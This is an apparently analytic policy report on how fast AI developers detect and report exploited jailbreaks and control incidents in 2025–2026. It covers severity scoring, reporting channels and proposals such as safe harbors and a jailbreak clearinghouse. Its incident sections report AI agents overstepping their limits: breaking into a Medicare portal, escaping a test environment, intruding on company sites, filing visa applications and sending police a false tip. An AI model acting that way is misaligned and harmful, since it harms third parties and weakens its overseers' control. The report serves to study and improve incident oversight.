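FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the two weakest models it tested, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that a jailbreak that works on one developer's weakly defended model will often fail on another's well-defended one. A jailbreak that gets past strong safeguards seems more likely to work on weaker ones too, though it could depend on a quirk of one company's filter. FAR.AI had no universal jailbreaks of the stronger models with which to test this.

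Some jailbreaks don't fit the first pattern. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked directly on frontier systems. Attackers can experiment on a small model on their own computers, where no developer can see them, so the first sign in a developer's logs might be a successful attack.

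A new generation of models won't necessarily be safer. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into safeguards.

### How long shared jailbreaks last

Some jailbreaks keep working long after they become public. *Security Stress Test* (2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, in May 2026. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

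Better-defended models may have this problem too. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article from 5 December, reports a researcher's claim that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still works and that the company doesn't answer emails about its mistakes. The researcher and collaborators from the institute that runs CERT/CC had described several jailbreaks in July. If the claim is right, at least one of them may have kept working for more than four months after its discoverers wrote about it. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish how severe the jailbreak is.

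Criminals also share jailbreaks with each other. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* that a hacker had turned a jailbreak of Claude into a commercial service for attacks, and that cybercriminals had begun to test and spread the technique. Customers of such a service don't need to know how to find a jailbreak, so the time an expert takes to find one is weak evidence of how quickly other criminals can start using it.

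These cases can't be used to estimate an average lifetime, because people are more likely to write about a jailbreak that survives than one that stops working overnight. To measure lifetimes, researchers would have to collect jailbreaks on the day they appear online and test each one regularly until it fails. The software studies did something similar with attack dates. Without such data, a developer has to assume that a leaked jailbreak will keep working until the developer has blocked it and checked the result.

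### Who gains from an early warning

Other developers can benefit a lot from a warning, especially those with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. A developer that blocks a jailbreak may push attackers to its competitors within hours. The best time to warn other developers is before the block or at the same moment, so that they can test their own models and watch for these attackers.

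A company can test its model quickly if the warning includes the jailbreak, since trying a known one on a few hundred requests takes far less time than searching for an unknown one. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. This helps only if the researchers know which companies to contact.

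People who run models with released weights gain less from a warning. A company that hosts such a model for customers can add a filter after a warning, but an attacker with a private copy can switch filters off. AISI also notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals that developers train into these models, so an attacker with a copy may not need a jailbreak at all. Davies estimates that models with released weights are 15 times as easy to compromise as closed ones. When a model's weights have been released, a warning is most useful to possible victims.

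Victims benefit from a warning whether or not the jailbreak works on other models. A new filter cuts off the attackers' access to the model, but it doesn't remove an intruder from a hospital's network or make stolen passwords safe. A developer can warn victims before it learns how the technique works or which other models are affected, but it needs to know who the victims are. If the developer can identify a target from its logs, it can phone that target on the first day. If it can tell only that the attackers were interested in, say, water companies, it would have to go through an authority or an industry group, and the warning would be less precise.

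### Scoring severity in 24 or 72 hours

A developer that has found an exploited jailbreak also has to judge how serious it is. Anthropic's draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), covers only cyber misuse and adds up scores on four axes. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

The first axis, capability gain, measures how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools do. A score of 4 means that the model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. If the score is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Unreliable answers lower the score, since an attacker who needs an expert to pick out the good ones has gained less.

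Breadth measures how many distinct targets, tasks or kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, and a technique that works for only one vulnerability scores zero. Ease of weaponization measures the effort needed to turn the jailbreak into a working attack once an attacker has it. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

The next table estimates how much of this a developer could do in the time that the shortest reporting laws allow.

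| Axis | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | A rough guess from the answers in the logs | A first opinion from experts who have checked some of the answers |
| Breadth | Results from a quick automated test | Fairly reliable |
| Ease of weaponization | What the known attackers had to do | Fairly reliable, if the developer has tried it with less skilled users |
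| Discoverability | Whether the jailbreak is on public sites | Still uncertain if criminals share it privately |

Breadth is the easiest to measure quickly because a developer can automate the tests. FAR.AI, for example, ran several hundred thousand prompts for its leaderboard. Capability gain is harder to measure because somebody has to compare the answers with what other available tools can do, and the result changes as those tools improve. In 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A jailbreak that gives attackers something new in January may therefore give them much less by summer.

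Discoverability is a poor measure for jailbreaks that attackers are already exploiting. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find can score zero, even if a state-backed group has already found it and is using it to attack people. The low score is a reasonable forecast of how many others will find the jailbreak, but it doesn't measure the danger to current victims.

An error of one level can also change the right deadline. If each level is five times as serious as the last, moving up one level could raise the harm in the earlier cost model from 0.1 to 0.5 units per hour, which would move the best time for a single report from 72 hours to 24. So if a law required a 24-hour warning only at CJS-3 or above, a developer might spend the first day deciding between CJS-2 and CJS-3.

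The draft treats the calculated score as a minimum, which suits staged reporting. Assessors may raise it for reasons that the four axes miss, such as a jailbreak that combines with another open weakness to create a greater risk, but they can't lower it. If that rule applied to a first-day score based on incomplete facts, developers would have a reason to start low or delay scoring. It would be better to give a range in the early warning, such as "CJS-2 to CJS-4", and calculate the official score after at least 72 hours, when experts have looked at the answers.

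The industry is moving toward a common scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google worked with Anthropic on the draft, and that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws, and grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A shared scale would let an authority compare reports from different companies, but two companies could still score the same jailbreak differently. Nobody will know how consistent the scores are until several teams rate the same jailbreaks separately under a time limit.

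### Whether reports reach the developer

Developers can't fix or report a jailbreak they haven't heard about. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies that sell AI products receive vulnerability reports. They found that 96 companies (36%) had no public channel for reports, and another 21 offered only an email address or similar contact, without a formal process.

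Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports about them and eight excluded them. So about 1% of all the companies studied explicitly accepted jailbreak reports, though some with general policies might also accept them.

Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding various AI problems, seven said the behavior was expected, and five said the problem couldn't be reproduced reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first argument makes sense if a curious user gets a rude answer, but not if a criminal is using the jailbreak to attack someone else. And a company can read a report about a jailbreak that attackers are using even if it can't prevent every jailbreak.

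The 36% figure overstates how many of the developers covered by the new AI laws lack a channel. Piao and colleagues took their companies from market lists that include sellers of data tools and AI applications. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel. The data also end in August 2025, before Anthropic opened its program for Fable 5. For the largest developers, the main problem is that their channels exclude jailbreaks.

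Google's alternative is a set of feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the jailbreak that produced it. They received no acknowledgement after using the thumbs-down button, and the separate form for legal complaints came with no promise of action. A researcher who saw criminals selling a jailbreak of a Google model would have trouble using these tools to alert the right team.

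A working channel could greatly shorten the detection lag. In the earlier example, attackers began using a jailbreak on 1 March and the developer noticed it on 20 March. If a researcher had seen it for sale and reported it on 5 March, and the developer had read the report that day, the lag would have been 4 days instead of 19.

Some developers may not want to hear about vulnerabilities in their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' risks because the records could later help people sue it for negligence. A deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware of a vulnerability adds to this incentive if an unread report doesn't count as awareness.

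A promise to respond helps only if the response is quick. Among policies that mention AI, 65% included a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others, but the promised times ranged from "within 90 days" to "as soon as possible". If a 72-hour deadline started only when a company read a report of an exploited jailbreak, the company could take the full 90 days to read it and still meet the deadline.

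## Records of real AI misuse and how late it was reported

The dates of real incidents show how long developers take to notice harm and then tell anyone about it. Few cases of deliberate misuse have complete dates, because attackers don't announce when they started and developers rarely publish when they told each victim. The cases with the most complete dates are control incidents, in which an AI agent did something nobody had instructed it to do. These are good evidence of where developers are slow, though they are only weak evidence about attackers.

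### Two cases of deliberate misuse

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that was using its model Claude. In its public account of 13 November 2025, the company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had targeted about thirty organizations and got into a small number of them. During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

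The reporting lag was therefore about ten days at most, while the public waited two months. Victims of an exploited jailbreak should be told well before the public, but Anthropic's account gives no date for any single notice, so the first victim might have heard within 24 hours or on the tenth day. It also omits when the attacks began, so the detection lag is unknown.

Even after two months, Anthropic got the attack's speed wrong in its published account. The day after publication, it corrected the speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error would have made no difference to a victim, which is a reason not to hold back a warning until every detail is certain.

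In the second case, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Staff considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the case did not meet the company's reporting threshold, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI contacted the police afterward.

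The reporting lag was about eight months. A 24-hour deadline would not have shortened it unless the threshold for reporting had also been lower. The decision whether to report was harder than it looks in hindsight. Most people who write violent things to a chatbot never hurt anyone, so a much lower threshold would send the police many false alarms.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also publish threat reports on the misuse of their models. Each report usually covers several cases, so a case's publication date depends partly on when the next report is due. The reports are useful for learning what attackers do, but they seldom give enough dates to calculate either lag.

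### Where the time went

Besides the two misuse cases, the table lists six control incidents from 2026. "Unknown" means the developer's and journalists' accounts used here give no date.

| Case and developer | First activity | Detection | Report to a victim or authority | Public | Detection lag | Reporting lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage campaign, Anthropic | Unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days | 13 November 2025 | Unknown | Up to 10 days |
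| Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI | Unknown | June 2025 | After the shooting in February 2026 | February 2026 | Unknown | About 8 months |
| Medicare portal, OpenAI | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Gemini intrusions, Google | May 2026 | Late July | Unknown | 18 September | 51–91 days | Unknown |
| False police tip, Anthropic | 18 July 2026 | Late September | 7 October | 9 October | 65–74 days | 7–16 days |
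| Visa applications, Anthropic | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | October | Unknown | Unknown |
| Wiki incident, OpenAI | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Early September | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hugging Face breach, OpenAI | July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | By late August | Unknown | Unknown |

In the ranges, "late" means the 21st of the month or after. Only the Medicare portal and police tip cases have enough dates to estimate both lags, and neither was deliberate misuse.

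The dates of the breach at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, are unusually well documented because an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal and took non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August.

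Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, dates the Philadelphia tip to 18 July, citing a local television station. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) is the source for the date Anthropic told the police.

The next table shows how much sooner the victims would have heard if the developer had met a 72-hour deadline or had detected the incident in half the time.

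| Case | Actual time from first activity to report | With a report 72 hours after detection | With half the detection lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare portal | 83 days | 57 days | 56 days |
| False police tip | 81 days | 68–77 days | 44–49 days |

The totals are almost the same, but the deadline would have helped the Australian government much more than the Philadelphia police. It would have brought the Medicare report forward by 26 days, about as much as halving the detection lag. It would have brought the police tip forward by only 4 to 13 days, while faster detection would have saved more than a month. OpenAI may have noticed the Medicare breach before 12 August, in which case a deadline would have saved even more time.

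OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) begins its account of the discovery with the Hugging Face breach, so that breach probably prompted the review. Without the review, the agent's visit to the portal might never have been discovered.

Detection took roughly two months or more in each of the three control incidents with usable dates, even though the developers had arranged the tests and no criminal was trying to hide. Finding an attacker among millions of customers could take longer, but it could also be quicker, because developers scan customer traffic for misuse, whereas the Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models.

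A developer that detects an attack late may also have deleted some of the evidence. Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days when it launched Claude Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. If a developer deleted ordinary traffic after 30 days and noticed an attack on day 54, it would have lost the records of the first 24 days. It might then be unable to identify the earliest victims, however quickly it reported the attack.

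### A month spent finishing the investigation

OpenAI apologized to Australia on 28 September. According to Fischer and Presta, the company admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that OpenAI should have alerted the government earlier. The changes he outlined included immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*.

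The company made these admissions under pressure, after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that it had taken too long to reveal the breach, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). But the timeline supports what the company admitted.

Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, began checking the reported weakness on Monday 14 September and confirmed it the next day. It was strengthening its systems while the checks went on. With a much shorter message saying where to look, the agency could probably have started in mid-August. During the 29 days OpenAI spent on its own investigation, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

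OpenAI could have sent a confidential warning in August that gave the date and the name of the portal, said that it was still checking for patient records, and sent the answer later. The best argument for waiting is that its email could then include the reassurance that it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records", which may have taken weeks to check. A warning without that sentence might have caused alarm about people's health data, but if it was confidential, it would have alarmed a few security staff rather than millions of patients.

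The same delay could have been far more harmful if attackers had used a jailbreak to break into the portal, because a human intruder who kept access would have had another month to copy records. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had kept access to the server, so the harm in this case may have ended within an hour or two.

OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the matter nine days after the email arrived.

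The reporting lag doesn't include this delay, because it ends when the developer tells someone outside the company. A developer could meet a 24-hour deadline for an early warning and still leave the victim unaware for another day and a half. OpenAI could have prevented the delay by phoning, and the agency could have prevented it by checking the inbox more often, especially since its security operations center works around the clock.

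### Incidents that became public through the press

Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies in May, during a test run by the outside evaluator Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports, citing an Irregular spokesperson, that the relevant developers heard about the intrusions in late July. Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal approached it. Google's security team contacted the three companies, but Google didn't give the date in its statement.

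Google hadn't disclosed the intrusions because it didn't consider them "misalignment", meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), the company called them "mistaken identity", because the model mistook the websites for part of the test and stopped each time. That matters for judging the model, but it still intruded on three companies' sites. On 30 July, 50 days before Google confirmed these intrusions, Anthropic had published its account of three intrusions by its own model during testing.

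A group of OpenAI's agents targeted a German wiki from May to July. Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI later denied that its lawyers had pressured the employees. At least as Fortune describes it, this denial doesn't address the claim about executives.

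OpenAI did classify the wiki incident as misalignment, but it still kept quiet about it. In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behavior. Google had kept quiet about its own incident because it wasn't misalignment. If developers choose the categories, they can also avoid reporting jailbreaks, for example by treating an exploited jailbreak as an ordinary breach of the terms of use.

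Someone may have received a confidential report even when nothing was made public. Google contacted the companies that Gemini had entered, and they may have heard long before the public did. The roughly eight weeks between Irregular's notice and Google's confirmation are therefore the delay in publication, which may differ from the delay in telling victims.

OpenAI was more open about the Hugging Face breach, in which its agents had escaped a test environment. Fischer and Presta note that it published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation, which the AI evaluation nonprofit METR published on 26 August. The EU's AI Office still opened its inquiry because it found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. Even a detailed public report may not give a regulator the information it needs, and a deadline alone can't solve this because a developer can report on time and still leave out important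 facts.

### Incidents that nobody has reported

Eight cases can show where developers lost time, but not how common long delays are. Developers kept the Gemini and wiki incidents from the public until journalists found out, but that doesn't indicate how many others remain secret.

The known cases could make delays look either longer or shorter than they usually are. Journalists are more likely to write about a two-month delay than about a company that phoned the victim the same afternoon, which makes delays look longer. But incidents with long delays also take longer to enter the record, which makes delays look shorter. If an incident began on 1 October 2026 and took 81 days to report, as the police tip did, it wouldn't be reported until 21 December, so a count made in early December would miss it but include quicker cases from October.

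Deliberate misuse is probably even harder to count. Australia's government could release its own emails because OpenAI eventually wrote to it. But a small company that loses money to thieves may never learn that they used an AI model, and the model's developer may never connect a suspicious account with the theft, leaving neither with a complete case to report.

A mandatory confidential report would fill some of these gaps if it recorded the dates of first known activity, detection and first notice to a victim. An authority could then publish the typical lags between these dates without naming anyone. The eight cases here can't provide a reliable average, because only two of them have both of the dates needed to calculate a lag.

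### The Fable 5 shutdown

The government learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak quickly and acted before anyone had settled how serious it was. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to the jailbreak, which Amazon's researchers had found. Amazon is also Anthropic's largest investor and one of the companies that host its models.

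The export control order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

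The administration had relied on a partner it considered highly credible. In its statement on the evening of the order, Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known software flaws, and had determined that other public models could find them too.

Anthropic later tested this more thoroughly, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic names could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This evidence suggests that the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from other models.

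Anthropic's first statement was also incomplete. It described the model identifying flaws but didn't mention the exploit code, the most worrying part of the later account. The omission doesn't change the conclusion, since weaker models could write the code too, but an official who relied on that first statement would not have known about the code.

These tests come from Anthropic, which has a strong interest in the result. The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't confirm that result, because by then Anthropic had added a classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be the closest thing to a technical assessment from the government, but the account of it is Anthropic's.

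The government had reason to move fast. If the jailbreak had been universal, every extra day could have let attackers use one of the most capable hacking tools available, and Anthropic's word alone wasn't a safe basis for leaving the model online. But the most important check, giving the same tasks to weaker models and comparing the answers, was simple. Anthropic had done a first version of it by the evening of the order, and government testers could have repeated it without relying on the company.

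A one-day pause for such a check is worthwhile unless a real jailbreak does more than about 13 times as much damage per day as a shutdown. This rough estimate uses the earlier cost model's 40% chance that a first-day report is wrong and assumes that the check always gives the right answer. Waiting avoids a needless 19-day shutdown if the report is wrong but allows one more day of harm if it is right, so the break-even ratio is 0.4 × 19 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 12.7.

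A jailbreak that attackers were using against power grids or banks could easily pass that level. The expected harm on the first day would be much lower for a jailbreak that only researchers had demonstrated. Officials therefore need to know from the first message whether there is reliable evidence of active exploitation. None of the accounts of Fable 5 describes such evidence.

The shutdown also had lasting drawbacks. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The shutdown also gives developers a reason to fear reporting deadlines, although no deadline caused it. A developer that expects an early warning to take its model offline within hours may wait until it can prove that the jailbreak is minor, which could mean another delay like the month OpenAI spent on Medicare.

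## What experts, developers and governments propose for AI

In October 2026 the White House told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately. By November, White House officials were worried that fear of penalties would keep developers from disclosing them. The Fable 5 shutdown might have the same effect. Most other proposals also try to get developers to report sooner and more openly. These proposals are based on expert judgement and a few recent cases, because nobody has measured how a deadline affects reports of exploited jailbreaks.

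### The White House demand

The Super Intelligence Force took its first "action" after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed visa applications, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force called on developers to remedy any harm quickly. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

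Neither Stan nor Hoefer mentions what event should trigger reporting. Without a defined trigger, a developer could investigate for a month, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, and still claim to have reported immediately after reaching a conclusion.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The window ends on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, is responsible for designing a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The state AI laws don't mention jailbreaks, so the system could fill a gap. But the task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at the October meeting, so reporting may remain voluntary.

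On 3 December the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These pledges are voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the dates concerns incident reporting, and "immediately" appears to be the only reporting deadline the task force has announced.

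### Voluntary practices and near misses

The day after the October meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to Hoefer, the agencies advise developers to keep logs that nobody can alter without detection, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause, and strengthen controls before restarting the system. The agencies also opened channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses. They define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer mentions no deadline in hours or days.

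Two ideas from the practices, good logs and reports of near misses, would also help with criminals' jailbreaks, although these aren't primarily control incidents and the practices don't apply to them directly. Good logs would help a developer find the earliest victims of an attack it noticed late. Near-miss reports would cover attackers who jailbreak a model and use its help to try to break into a hospital's systems, but fail. The state laws don't require a report of such an attack, even though it shows that the jailbreak works and whom the attackers are targeting.

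The main objection to reporting near misses is the workload. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that a wider reporting duty may burden both developers and authorities, especially if somebody has to read every report. They also cite the opposing argument that harms that look insignificant individually can be severe in total. For jailbreaks, defining a near miss to require a working jailbreak and a real target would meet much of the workload objection, because developers wouldn't have to report the many requests their models refuse.

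### A ladder from 72 hours to 90 days

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, published the most detailed timetable for comment on 4 August 2026, in a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). People from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Members of the exchange would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would notify affected organizations, look for recurring failures and publish advice. The exchange is modeled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety.

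The last column applies the deadlines to the invented parcel-company theft, assuming that they all run from day 22, when the developer confirmed the exploitation.

| Step | Deadline | Day in the invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell customers about a credible data exposure | 72 hours | None due, since the developer's own data was safe |
| Send the exchange a confidential first report | 4 business days | 26 to 28, depending on weekends |
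| Send customers an advisory | 14 days | 36 |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days | 52 |
| Report on the status of the remedy | 90 days | 112 |

Cybersecurity Dive, which reported the deadlines of 72 hours, four business days and 30 days, doesn't mention what starts each clock.

Telling customers before the exchange makes sense if the customers are the ones in danger, but the parcel company wasn't the developer's customer. If the developer relied on the exchange to pass on the warning and used all the time allowed, the company would hear on day 26 at the earliest, four days after the developer learned its name. The developer could warn the company much sooner by phoning it.

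The 30-day report is unlikely to help attackers in this case, because the developer blocked the jailbreak on day 25. If a jailbreak still worked after 30 days, the developer could hold the report back, since the deadline is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints". That exception is sensible but very broad, because a company's lawyers could probably find a legal constraint in most incidents.

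It is also unclear who would take part. Cybersecurity Dive notes that the alliance has more than 100 members, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. The Linux Foundation describes SAFE as a way to learn from incidents, with no focus on blame or enforcement, so a member that missed a deadline might face only disapproval from other members.

### Legal protection for candid reports

A candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that these details help people trying to prevent the next incident, but also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor build a case. Short deadlines increase this legal risk, because a first-day report contains guesses that may later look like admissions.

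In September 2026, the think tank GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. It recommends testing safe harbors, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. It also recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The brief's other proposals are specifying which data developers must keep, requiring independent investigations of serious incidents, and checking that developers carry out their plans to fix failures.

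The brief's main evidence is the Hugging Face breach. California officials said the breach didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and EU rules didn't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The case is good evidence of gaps in the rules, but it doesn't show that a safe harbor would lead to more reports. A pilot is a reasonable way to test whether it would.

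Protecting developers that report might work better than fining those that don't, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a developer that stays silent has a 20% chance of being exposed and then losing $50 million in court, an expected loss of $10 million. If it reports, there is a 50% chance that a plaintiff obtains the report and wins $30 million, an expected loss of $15 million, so silence is cheaper. A safe harbor that kept the report out of court and cut the plaintiff's chance of winning to 20% would reduce the expected loss from reporting to $6 million. Without a safe harbor, a fine for silence would have to exceed $25 million to make reporting cheaper, because the developer would have only a 20% chance of paying it. The maximum fine for a first violation under the three state AI laws is $1 million.

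Those laws exempt reports from public-records requests, but that alone wouldn't stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy in a lawsuit.

The White House has moved toward protecting AI companies from liability. In mid-October, Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. At a White House meeting on 12 November, task force officials asked agencies to cap companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer, according to one unnamed official cited in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). They reportedly argued that the standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents may be outdated and may discourage companies from sharing critical information. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes the limit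 as applying to companies that report critical incidents.

Limiting what regulators can do would still leave private plaintiffs free to sue, so it would remove only part of the fear of legal consequences. Much broader protection from liability is controversial even among developers. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, a bill that would limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and that OpenAI backed away from its support after a public backlash.

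A safe harbor can be much narrower than that bill. It could prevent an early report from being used as evidence in court but leave the developer liable for the harm, which a plaintiff would have to prove with other evidence. It could also apply only to developers that report on time and warn any victims they can identify. Otherwise a developer could get protection by telling an agency, even if it never warned the parcel company.

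### Telling every affected developer at once

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, modeled on CERT/CC. Researchers and users would send it jailbreaks at any time of year, once their identities are verified. It would grade each jailbreak on a common scale, then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give developers "reasonable time to fix" the problem. Afterward, the researcher could publish and would receive credit and a bounty. The clearinghouse would also release statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long fixes take for each model.

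Their evidence comes mostly from reporting jailbreaks themselves. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and has contacts at others, yet it found that developers dispute how severe jailbreaks are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee to act. Those are good reasons to have an outside coordinator. Google objects that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, but this affects how long the embargo should be more than whether to tell other developers.

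Simultaneous notice could reach other developers before attackers switch to their models, but it gives more organizations the details. If six developers and one agency each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 7%, far below the 29% at which a longer deadline started to become the better choice in the earlier cost model.

The clearinghouse is better suited to jailbreaks that researchers have demonstrated than to ones that criminals are already using. Victims aren't on its list of recipients, and it would grade a jailbreak before notifying anyone. Grading first is fine if nobody is under attack, but when a jailbreak is already being exploited, the clearinghouse should send a warning before grading it.

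FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026, already lets a researcher send one form to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. Researchers can also use it to send a report into CERT/CC's coordination process. To design the tool, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (*FLARE-AI*, 2026).

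Of the 12 reporting systems studied, only three accept anonymous reports and eight coordinate with other organizations. Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Researchers wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on, such as the model's version and whether someone had used it through a website or a programming interface. As a compromise, FLARE-AI's form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, with some questions appearing only when relevant.

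Outside reports can shorten the time to detection even when developers monitor their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents weren't necessarily misuse, so the share for jailbreaks could be quite different.

However, FLARE-AI can't make anyone respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is at an early stage and depends on developers' willingness to engage. It also sends reports only to the recipients the researcher chooses.

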